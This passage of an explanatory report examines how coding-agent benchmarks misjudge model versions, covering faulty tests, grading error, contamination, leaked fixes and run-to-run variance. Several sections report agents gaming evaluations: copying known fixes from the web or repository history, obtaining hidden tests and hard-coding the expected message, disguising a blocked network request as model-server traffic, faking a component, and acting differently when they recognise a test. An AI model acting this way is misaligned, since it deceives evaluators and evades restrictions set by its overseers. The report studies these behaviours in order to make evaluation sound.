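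These percentages apply only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. About 82 of them were faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the other 362 were not checked. The audit was also more likely to find some faults than others, because OpenAI chose tasks that models tended to fail. That sample was likely to include tasks whose tests reject correct patches, but it probably left out most tasks with weak tests, which are easy to pass.

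Deleting the 82 tasks would bias the benchmark in o3's favor. They were on the list because o3 had trouble with them, so removing them would raise o3's score more than that of a model with different weaknesses.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too.

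An automated filter first checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In the first review, investigator agents built on Codex examined each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The agents could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which sometimes clarifies what the description leaves open. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken (34.1%).

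The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI takes this to mean that the agents were conservative. But the engineers formed their first opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution, so they may also have called some tasks underspecified that the surrounding code would have made clear. OpenAI finally estimated that about 30% of the tasks were faulty and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

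If 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, an agent with a pass rate of 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. It passed 587 tasks, but only 512 are sound, so at least 75 of its passes were on broken tasks. If it passed all 219 broken tasks, it solved only 368 of the sound ones, or 72%. Its success rate on sound tasks could therefore be anywhere from 72% to 100%.

Agents can pass many broken tasks. Weak tests make passing easier than it should be, and an agent may still pass tests that are too strict by guessing the expected detail, or by knowing it because the original fix was in its training data.

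A later revision of the benchmark supports OpenAI's estimate of 30%. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, for a total of 480 (66%). Of these, 247 had faults in the grading software or the container, such as a script that ran the whole project's tests and used up the available memory, and 21 had miscellaneous changes or removals. The remaining 212 tasks (29% of the benchmark) had missing requirements, contradictions, weak tests or descriptions that gave away the solution. That total is close to OpenAI's, although OpenAI did not list giveaway descriptions as a fault and the two teams may not have found the same tasks.

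### Wrong patches that pass

Finding false positives requires examining the patches that passed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) did this by writing stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. Its software first had a language model add tests for code near the reference solution that the existing tests never ran. It then generated subtly wrong patches that still passed, and wrote further tests to catch them. The new tests rejected about one in five (2,184 of 11,041) patches that had counted as successes for 30 leading agents.

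Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. In one Django task, the reference solution converts a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The new test uses a password of another type and rejects them. Yu and colleagues call the original test weak, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so one could also say that the new test enforces a requirement missing from the issue. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the SWE-ABS team had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on behaviour specific to the reference solution. Some of the 2,184 rejections may therefore still be mistaken.

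### How grading errors change the gap between versions

Let *p* be an agent's true success rate, *s* the share of its correct patches that the tests accept, and *f* the share of its wrong patches that they accept. Correct patches add *sp* to the pass rate. The remaining 1 − *p* of the patches are wrong, and they add *f*(1 − *p*). Therefore

observed pass rate = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If *s* and *f* are the same for both versions, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (*s* − *f*). With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.2, a real gain of 4 points appears as 3.

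Measurement invariance fails when *s* or *f* differs between versions. Suppose both versions truly solve half the tasks and the tests accept 95% of their correct patches, but *f* is 0.2 for version A and 0.3 for version B:

- Version A: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 57.5%
- Version B: 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 62.5%

B appears 5 points better without having improved. This could happen if B's mistakes are subtler, or if its training rewarded it for passing tests and it learned to cover the cases that developers usually check. B also gains 5 points if *s* rises from 0.85 to 0.95 because it is more likely to guess names such as `get_annotation`.

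The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that differences of this size are realistic. The top agent on the leaderboard scored 78.8% with the original tests and 62.2% with the stronger ones. The second agent fell from 77.4% to 65.4% and moved into first place. If the stronger tests classify every patch correctly and the original tests rejected no correct patches, the original tests accepted 44% of the top agent's wrong patches (16.6 / 37.8) and 35% of the second agent's (12.0 / 34.6). In that case, the difference in acceptance rates turned the top agent's true deficit of 3.2 points into a lead of 1.4. Part of the difference may be luck, since an agent that benefits from weak tests is more likely to reach the top of a leaderboard.

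### What maintainers would merge

A patch can pass good tests and still be unwelcome because it is hard to read, duplicates existing code or ignores the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often this happens. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Five models wrote the patches, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

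Maintainers are not consistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate was still 24 points below the SWE-bench score on average (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points without it. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were rejected only for style or quality, but others broke different code or didn't fix the issue.

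The adjustment is imprecise because the 68% comes from 47 patches, which gives it a 95% margin of about 13 points either way. The adjusted rate for the model at 34% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%, even if the 34% were exact. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that reviewers' inconsistency affects human and AI patches in the same proportion.

The study is good evidence that a SWE-bench score overstates how many patches a project would accept as they stand. It doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable ones, and METR explicitly avoids that conclusion. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The models are more than a year old, so the gap may have changed.

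For comparisons between versions, the reasons for rejection are more useful than the average. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the merge rate hardly rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed and had only quality problems. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality. A test score would show the first improvement but could miss much of the second. METR also estimates that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this is weak evidence because the standard error is 5.5 points. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with an even larger standard error, when the estimate includes only models that were leading at their release.

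METR and OpenAI report very different results on false negatives, but they chose tasks differently and asked different questions. METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one, though a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of almost one in five. OpenAI found faults in more than half of the tasks it audited, but it had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing. It also asked whether the tests could reject correct work, not whether a maintainer would merge a particular patch.

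### FrontierCode and the judgement of one maintainer

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to grade patches by maintainers' standards. For the first version, Lu, Pan and colleagues recruited more than 20 open-source developers, who spent over 40 hours on each of 150 tasks (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). For each task, a maintainer writes criteria and marks as blockers those that a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted sum of the criteria it meets.

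Ordinary tests check behaviour. Other checks limit how many files and lines the patch may change, or run the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail. A language model judges style and design. Another tool uses a language model to adapt the tests to the names the agent chose, which would have avoided the `get_annotation` problem. Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tries to write a deliberately bad solution that passes, and then a valid but unusual one that fails.

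Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer misclassifications than other leading benchmarks, but they acknowledge that the criteria are subjective, and one of their examples shows how much can depend on a single opinion. The agent must route all warnings in a C++ project through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the standard error stream. The program prints the same text either way, but the patch fails a blocker because a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` could separate the lines. The objection is sound, but another maintainer might have merged the patch with a comment. METR measured how often its reviewers rejected work that had already been merged, whereas Lu and colleagues give no comparable figure for how often a second maintainer would choose the same blockers.

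Cognition also competes on its own benchmark. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the company's new model scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, close to the best models. The tasks are private, so outsiders can't check the criteria. To its credit, Cognition later published a much less flattering result in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which compares eight models. SWE-2 fell from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0, where it scored 23.9%. Version 2.0 has larger tasks and 43% more blockers, so the fall may reflect harder work, stricter standards or both.

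### Scores near the ceiling

As agents improve, grading errors make up more of their remaining failures. If the tests accept 95% of correct patches (*s* = 0.95) and 20% of incorrect ones (*f* = 0.2), an agent that truly solves half the tasks fails 42.5% of them. Correct patches that the tests rejected account for 2.5 of those points, or 6% of its failures. An agent that solves 98% of the tasks fails 6.5%, and wrongly rejected patches account for 4.9 of those points, or 75% of its failures. A better version of that agent has little room to gain except on faulty tasks, and its score can't rise above *s*.

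Repairing the tasks raises the highest score a model can reach, but strong models can still get close to it. On the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues kept, Claude Opus 5 solved 638 (99.4%) and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 636 (99.1%), so any successor to Opus 5 can gain at most four tasks. On a separate set of 51 hard tasks, the two scored 98.0% and 92.2%, a gap of three tasks. The benchmark still distinguishes weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at 87.2%, so whether it is too easy depends on which versions an evaluator compares.

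Gaps can also be small when scores are far from 100%. On FrontierCode 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by 54.6% to 44.2%. On version 2.0 it led by 45.5% to 17.7%, so the gap grew from about 10 points to 28. Cognition ran the same models on both versions, so readers can see how the change affected each score. An evaluator who moves to a harder benchmark should also run the old agent on it, since that agent's score on the old benchmark can't serve as the baseline.

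### Graders that are language models

When a language model does part of the grading, a new release of that model can change *s* and *f*. In the earlier calculation, a rise in *f* from 0.2 to 0.3 produced a gain of 5 points. A more lenient grader would have the same effect, even on the same patches. A hosted grader can also change without notice, just like the agent under test.

The simplest protection is to save every patch and regrade both versions' patches with the same grader, in random order. This costs much less than running the agents again. If an old version's patches are gone, its only score comes from the old grader and can't be compared precisely with the new version's.

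The evaluator should also keep a fixed set of patches that people have judged. Suppose it contains 50 correct and 50 wrong patches. If the grader accepts 8 of the wrong ones in January and 15 in June, *f* has apparently risen from 16% to 30%, and new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. An open-weight grader on the evaluator's own server avoids unannounced changes, but it may grade code less accurately.

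*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing a model-based grader's accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people before relying on it. The paper found that the grader in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, accepted empty replies as correct on some of them.

### An audit procedure

Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether a task can be solved only by an agent with the ability in question, whether a positive result means the agent succeeded, and whether the benchmark's makers report its weaknesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven had faults in the tasks, seven had faults in the grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. An evaluator comparing two versions can adapt the checklist into a shorter audit.

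An evaluator who already runs the reference solution to check the machines can also run an empty patch, which should fail every task. On τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks because those requests were impossible and the correct outcome was no change. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. These two checks take little effort, but they can't find most of the faults in this section. The reference solution passes an overly strict test because it has the function name the test expects, and an empty patch usually fails even a weak test.

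**Reviewers should check both failures and passes without knowing the version.** The evaluator removes version names and shuffles the patches so that reviewers don't look harder for excuses when the new version fails. Reviewers should see passing and failing patches from both versions. Reviewing only failures can only raise scores, and reviewing only one version's failures favours that version. Dan and colleagues included a review of failed attempts by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which may have missed faults that affected only other models. This is probably a small problem, since that review added only 39 of the 200 tasks flagged by their final two audits.

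Suppose reviewers check 50 passes and 50 failures from each version in the running example, in which A resolved 300 of 500 tasks and B resolved 315:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes that were wrong | 5 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Failures that were correct | 4 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Estimated correct patches | 300 × 0.90 + 200 × 0.08 = 286 | 315 × 0.84 + 185 × 0.04 = 272 |

After the review, B's lead of 15 tasks becomes a deficit of 14, so the lead is not secure. The standard error of that difference is about 23 tasks, which is too large to conclude that A is better.

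**Each suspected fault should be confirmed by running code**, because automated reviewers raise false alarms. In the study by Dan and colleagues, engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a stricter rule. To prove that a test is too strict, an agent must write a patch that follows the description but differs from the reference solution in the disputed detail, and the test must reject it. Someone still has to judge whether the alternative patch is reasonable.

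**Evaluators can repair or remove faulty tasks.** Dan and colleagues added missing requirements to the descriptions but discarded most tasks whose tests were wrong. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference solution, then solved each task from the edited description, and the repair counted only if that solution passed. The 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review, about two hours per flagged task. A smaller team can do spot checks instead. *UserSWE* (2026) describes an audit after each batch of runs in which an agent applies a list of 13 checks. The audit takes about one person-day.

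An evaluation should report scores on both the full and the cleaned task set. The full set keeps the result comparable with published scores, and the cleaned set shows how much the faulty tasks contributed. For example, if the audit removes 80 of the 500 tasks, and A resolves 262 of the remaining 420 while B resolves 267, B's lead has shrunk from 15 tasks to 5. The other 10 came from the faulty tasks.

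## Leaked answers and shortcuts that newer versions use more

An agent can pass even fair tests without working out the fix itself, because the fix for a task from a public project is usually online.

### Contamination, run-time leaks and ordinary research

A task is contaminated if the model read the fix during training. A run-time leak occurs when the agent finds the fix while working on the task, for example on the project's website or in later code left in the container. Cutting off internet access doesn't remove what the model learned in training, and a model with no memory of a task can still copy the solution from a web page.

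Ordinary research can look much like a run-time leak. Developers read documentation, search for error messages and look through a project's history to learn why a line of code is there. *BeyondSWE* notes that products such as Codex and Claude Code increasingly offer web search for this kind of work. A practical test is whether the information existed before the original fix, because the developer who wrote that fix could have used only what was already available.

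Copying an existing fix makes a benchmark score misleading, because the score is meant to measure whether the agent can repair bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Outside a benchmark, if a customer's bug has already been fixed in the original project, finding and copying that fix is good work.

Both problems tend to be worse for the newer version. Suppose version A's training data ends in January 2025 and version B's in January 2026. If 100 of the 500 tasks come from fixes made between those dates, only B can have seen them in training. B may also have seen more copies of the older tasks, because people keep posting and discussing benchmark solutions. B's whole lead in the running example could come from remembering a decisive detail in 15 tasks that A failed. A more resourceful agent is also more likely to find run-time leaks, because it looks in more places and searches for longer. Two versions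 that are equally good at repairing unfamiliar code would then get different scores, so measurement invariance fails.

### Evidence of contamination in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because of faulty tests and partly because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these tasks comes from the web framework Django. Its hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue text doesn't explicitly request. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 named the parameter and linked it to Django 4.1, the release that introduced it.

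OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the reference solution and the tests, and could vary its prompts over 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from one fix word for word, and Gemini gave the exact line numbers of another.

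This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. But OpenAI published examples without a count, so the examples don't show how much contamination raised any model's score or whether it favoured newer versions. Persistent questioning can also bring out details that an agent wouldn't use while working on an issue, but a model that can't quote a fix may still remember enough to choose the right file or parameter name. The same method found rarer and milder signs of contamination on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete reference solution.

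### Memorisation notes in model releases

In April 2026, two companies mentioned memorisation when they released new models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) put an asterisk beside the SWE-Bench Pro scores, with the note "labs have noted evidence of memorization" (quoted in Ganhotra, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 on that benchmark by 64.3% to 58.6%, so OpenAI had an interest in casting doubt on the scores, but its earlier findings make the concern credible.

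In a footnote to the release of Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports that memorisation screens flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual, and that the new model's margin over Opus 4.6 holds when those problems are excluded. The footnote doesn't give the number of flagged problems, the adjusted scores or the screening method, so readers can't tell how much of the margin remained.

The screening method matters because a screen can introduce its own bias. Short repairs often match the reference solution by coincidence, so a screen that flags close matches will flag more patches from the new version simply because it solves more tasks. If the screen flags 40 of B's 315 successes, and A solved 30 of the same tasks, removing all 40 from both versions' results leaves 275 successes for B and 270 for A. B's lead shrinks from 15 tasks to 5, even if every match was a coincidence. The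 evaluator should at least screen both versions and remove every task flagged for either one.

### Disguising the repository

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied two screens to SWE-bench Verified. In the first, human experts gave a model the task's ID and a few parts of the issue text, revealed more in each round, and checked the replies for details they hadn't supplied. For every model, they found evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks. Merely naming an affected file could count as evidence, though a model might infer that from general knowledge of a famous project. For more than 18% of the tasks, however, the model recalled specific parts of the fix or the tests.

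For the second screen, software disguised the repositories. It replaced the project's own names, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also reordered definitions, rewrote code near the fix and reworded the issue. Resolve rates fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for three models, and by 14.4 points for a fourth that attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall. Renaming alone lowered the rates by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue made no difference for two of the three models tested that way, so paraphrasing issue texts is a poor check for contamination.

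Disguising a repository also prevents an agent from using legitimate knowledge of it. A developer who has used Django for years finds the right file faster than a newcomer, and an agent should get credit for the same familiarity. To check whether the disguise made the tasks themselves harder, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise.

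This is only weakly reassuring. On the older tasks, GPT-5.4-mini had about a quarter fewer successes with the disguise. The same proportional drop on the new tasks would be only four or five successes, and chance could hide a difference that small. The new tasks were probably also harder. Without the disguise, the model solved 46.8% of the old tasks and a smaller share of the new ones, but contamination and difficulty could each explain part of that gap.

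### Cursor's open and restricted runs

An evaluator can measure run-time leaks more directly by closing them and rerunning the agent. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Naman Jain of the AI code editor company Cursor, describes such a study.

A model audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro at the highest reasoning effort ("Opus 4.8 Max"). The auditor read each problem statement and transcript without seeing whether the attempt had passed. In 57% of the attempts, the agent found the merged fix or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost verbatim. In 9%, it took the fix from later changes that were still stored in the repository. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts.

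Cursor then repeated the benchmark in a restricted setup that removed the repository's history and blocked all network access except to package registries. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point.

Opus 4.8 could apparently solve roughly three quarters of the copied tasks on its own. The 63% figure corresponds to about 400 successes, but the restricted score was lower by only about 103 tasks. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern with a frontier model that had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. It still solved 237 of them after they blocked the site. An evaluator who counts every copied solution as a failure will badly underestimate the agent.

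Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a model that competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's and promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative to the public ones. However, it reported the largest loss on SWE-Bench Pro for its own model, which makes the study more credible. A more serious limitation is that the restricted setup also blocks documentation and other legitimate uses of the web, so the losses don't measure copying alone. The losses also depend on the prompt. Jain notes that agents tried to find known fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping.

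### A lead of 14.8 points that shrinks to 6.0

Cursor ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has tasks in several programming languages. At maximum effort, the two Opus versions scored as follows:

| | Standard setup | Restricted setup | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | −0.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | −9.1 |
| Gap | 14.8 | 6.0 | −8.9 |

About 60% of the newer version's apparent gain disappears (8.9 / 14.8). Opus 4.8 still leads Opus 4.6, but by much less than the standard scores suggest.

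To see how this breaks measurement invariance, let *p* be an agent's success rate in the restricted setup, and let *r* be the share of its remaining failures that open access turns into passes. Ignoring any tasks that open access makes it fail,

standard score = *p* + *r*(1 − *p*).

For Opus 4.6, *r* is about 0.3 / 23.9, or 1%. For Opus 4.8, it is 9.1 / 18.0, or 51%. If two agents both solved 76% of the tasks in the restricted setup but had these different values of *r*, they would score about 76% and 88% in the standard setup. An evaluator would report a 12-point difference between agents that do equally well without outside help.

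The share of the lead that disappears depends on the settings. At high effort, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 falls from 7.0 points to 4.0, a loss of about 42%. At maximum effort, Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 falls from 8.5 points to 4.4. Anthropic may well have been right, based on its memorisation screen, that this lead didn't depend on memorised problems, but the screen wouldn't catch fixes that the agent found during the run. Jain gives no margins of error for these scores, so the percentages are approximate.

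GPT models didn't show the same escalation. At the "xhigh" effort setting, GPT-5.4 scored 3.8 points lower in the restricted setup than in the standard one, and GPT-5.5 scored 3.4 points lower. GPT-5.5 trailed GPT-5.4 by 1.2 points in the standard setup and by 0.8 in the restricted one. Open access raised both scores by similar amounts, so it hardly affected the comparison.

Rankings across companies changed more. Composer 2.5 ranked ninth of the 18 combinations of model and effort in the standard setup, ahead of every GPT entry, but last in the restricted setup.

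### Do other studies find the same pattern?

Gupta and colleagues tested only the leak through stored history. The public containers for SWE-Bench Pro show the project as it was before the fix, but many also hold later changes that an agent can read. The researchers ran 13 commercial models without internet access, both in the original containers and in copies without the later changes. Removing the changes lowered Opus 4.5's score by 0.9 points and Opus 4.6's by 6.9. Sonnet 4.5 lost 0.1 points and Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.7. Among GPT models, the loss grew from 0.6 points for GPT-5.2 to 3.3 for GPT-5.4.

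For the two Opus models, this changed which version came first:

| | Original containers | Later changes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| Gap (4.6 − 4.5) | +2.9 | −3.1 |

Each score comes from five runs and has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The margin for the difference between two scores is roughly 2.3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. However, Opus 4.6 ran at maximum effort and Opus 4.5 at high effort, so the difference in their use of history may come partly from the effort setting.

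These results support Cursor's claim that newer versions can gain more from leaks, but they conflict with its figure for Opus 4.6. That model's score fell by less than 1 point when Cursor closed the history and most of the web, but it fell by 6.9 points here when only the history was closed. The two teams used different harnesses and prompts, which could matter a great deal. For example, when Gupta and colleagues told four Qwen models to consult the project's history before editing, Qwen3.6 27B scored 66.8% in the original containers, compared with 51.4% without the instruction. Most of that gain came from access to the future fix, even though the instruction sounds like good engineering practice. The size of a model's loss when leaks are closed therefore depends partly on the setup and can't be carried over from one study to another.

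Newer or stronger models don't always use leaked answers more. Without any special instruction, Qwen3-Coder Next lost 14.4 points when the later changes were unavailable, while Qwen3.6 27B, which scored higher without them, lost 1.7. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts (5%), far less often than Cursor found for the earlier Opus 4.8. The tasks and harnesses differed, so this doesn't prove that Opus 5 is less prone to looking up answers, but it shows that evaluators need to measure the effect of leaks for each version.

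The problem extends beyond the SWE-bench family. *GameLogicBench* (2026) includes 20 tasks from public game projects. Of five agents that attempted them with and without internet access, four retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher with access. Each task is worth 5 points, so the result is better evidence of how common retrieval is than of how much it affects scores.

### Agents that infer they are being tested

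Some agents look for a known fix because they notice that the bug is old. In one of Cursor's transcripts, the task came from a 2019 issue in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed in the container, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that the issue had been solved and began to search for the solution.

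Other cases were more direct. One agent found an online copy of the benchmark that included the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another obtained the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message into its patch. In the Django task that led OpenAI to suspect contamination, GPT-5.2's reasoning included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

These are individual cases, and they don't show how often agents recognise a coding benchmark or whether newer versions do so more. An agent that mentions hidden tests may have read about them in its prompt rather than inferred that they exist. Gupta and colleagues tell the agent in one of their harness's standard prompts that there are hidden tests beyond those in the repository.

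Jain expects that agents may also behave differently when they know they are being tested, in ways that a restricted environment can't prevent. An agent might work more carefully than it would for a user, or aim only at what tests usually check. If B recognises tests more often than A, its benchmark lead may differ from its lead in everyday use, and it is hard to predict whether the benchmark will overstate or understate that lead. The evaluator can remove obvious clues, such as newer copies of the software under repair and prompts that mention hidden tests. Both versions should get the same remaining clues, although one may notice them more often than the other.

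### Remedies and the new threats they bring

**Fresh tasks.** The most direct protection against contamination is to use tasks newer than both versions' training data. Tasks published between the two training cutoffs favour the later version, because its training data may include the answers. Each new model has a later cutoff, so the task set needs regular replacement. The replacement tasks may be easier or harder, so both versions have to attempt the same set.

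Even then, a new set of tasks may change what the benchmark measures. According to VentureBeat, the data company Datacurve criticises tasks taken from public history because models may have seen the solutions and most of the tasks are small. Tasks in its own benchmark, DeepSWE, are much larger. Gupta and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.5 by 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro but trailed it by 2 on DeepSWE. Leaked fixes, faulty tests in SWE-Bench Pro, or a real difference in how well the two models handle larger tasks could each explain part of this reversal, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

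**Private repositories.** Code that was never public can't have entered training data through the open web, and an agent can't find its fixes there. The evaluator can therefore leave web search on, so the agent works much as it would for a user. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks. Ganhotra makes this complaint about the internal benchmarks that companies cite in product launches. Testing a hosted model also sends the code to its vendor, so the tasks stay unseen only if the vendor doesn't train on them. Results on one company's code may also not hold for other code.

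The choice of private tasks can introduce another bias. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres et al., 2026) presents 60 tasks, mostly in private codebases. Engineers built each task around a point where a frontier model had failed. If that model was version A or a closely related one, the tasks concentrate on A's weaknesses, and B could appear to have improved just because its weaknesses are different.

**Restricted environments.** Closing the network and removing later history works on existing benchmarks, where both versions already have published scores. But it doesn't address contamination, and agents may look for ways around it. In the runs by Dan and colleagues, Gemini disguised a forbidden request as traffic to its own model server, but the network controls blocked it. Some agents that couldn't download a software component made a fake one outside their patch. Their patches passed in the agents'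 own containers but failed when the evaluators applied them to a clean copy, so grading should always take place in a fresh container.

Strict rules can also penalise legitimate work. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a setup without web access, although some issue texts link to pages or images that the agent needs. If an agent's access to project history can't be switched off completely, an otherwise successful attempt counts as a failure when the transcript shows certain history look-ups, even if they didn't reveal the fix. A version that routinely checks old changes would lose points for a sensible habit. Removing from the history only the changes made after the task's starting point avoids this problem.

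Evaluators also need to check how old their containers are. SWE-bench's maintainers have removed future commit history from the benchmark's containers, but Cursor was still using copies from before that fix. Two teams can therefore report results under the same benchmark name when only one has closed the leak.

Reading transcripts shows how an agent reached its answer and can reveal leaks that nobody thought to close. It can't detect a remembered fix unless the agent mentions it. If a model reviews the transcripts, it will also make mistakes, so people should check a blinded sample of its verdicts.

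The most informative way to compare two versions is to run both with open web access and again with restricted access, then publish all four scores. If the newer version leads by a similar amount in both setups, retrieved fixes are unlikely to explain its lead. If the lead shrinks under restriction, the evaluator can review the tasks that the newer version passed only with open access and separate copied fixes from ordinary research. Some of those tasks will have changed from pass to fail by chance, so the evaluator needs repeated runs to identify the ones where access made the difference. Using two setups doubles the number of benchmark runs. A team that can run only one setup should restrict access for old public tasks and keep the web open for private tasks whose fixes are unpublished.

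## How many tasks and how many runs

An agent that attempts the same benchmark twice will usually get two different scores, because chance affects what it does on each task. More runs reduce this run-to-run error. They don't reduce task-sampling error, which comes from the choice of tasks in the benchmark and shrinks only when tasks are added. An evaluator with a limited budget therefore has to know which error could make the conclusion wrong.

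### Sixty thousand attempts at 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run error by testing three open-weight models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. They ran the whole benchmark ten times for each pairing at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0, the model should always pick the most probable one.

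Across the twelve settings, the best and worst of ten identical benchmark runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. For example, Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness averaged 23.9%, with runs ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

The variation persisted at temperature 0. The server's token probabilities fluctuate slightly between requests, and a tiny difference can change which token is most probable. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add an `__iter__` method to Django's `Paginator` class. Two attempts at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". One attempt searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The other searched a whole directory, read more of the code and resolved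 the task.

Attempts at the same task usually diverge early, and every later step then builds on different text. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the first difference appeared at a median of token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0.

Lowering the temperature can also change the agent's ability. In that harness, DeepSWE-preview resolved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, partly for this reason.

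No model in this study averaged more than 63.8%, while today's leading models have passed 80%. An agent that solves nearly every task every time has less room to vary, although a harder benchmark would probably bring the variation back. Both harnesses also kept the full conversation, whereas many products use compaction, shortening or summarising earlier steps when the conversation grows too long. Bjarnason and colleagues left the effect of compaction to future work, but it could well add variation, since two summaries of the same work may omit different details.

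### From single tasks to the error of a score

Suppose an agent passes task *i* with probability *pᵢ*. The result is 1 or 0, and its variance is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). This is zero for a task that the agent always or never passes, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the chance is one half. If the attempts are independent, the run-to-run variance of a score on *N* tasks is

*w* / *N*,

where *w* is the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). With *w* = 0.08 and 500 tasks, the standard deviation is √(0.08 / 500) = 0.013, or 1.3 points.

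A value of 0.08 for *w* is realistic. Two attempts at a task have different outcomes with probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), so *w* = 0.08 means that about 16% of outcomes change when the evaluator reruns the benchmark. In the Qwen Code study, about 12% changed. The median standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues found corresponds to *w* = 0.11.

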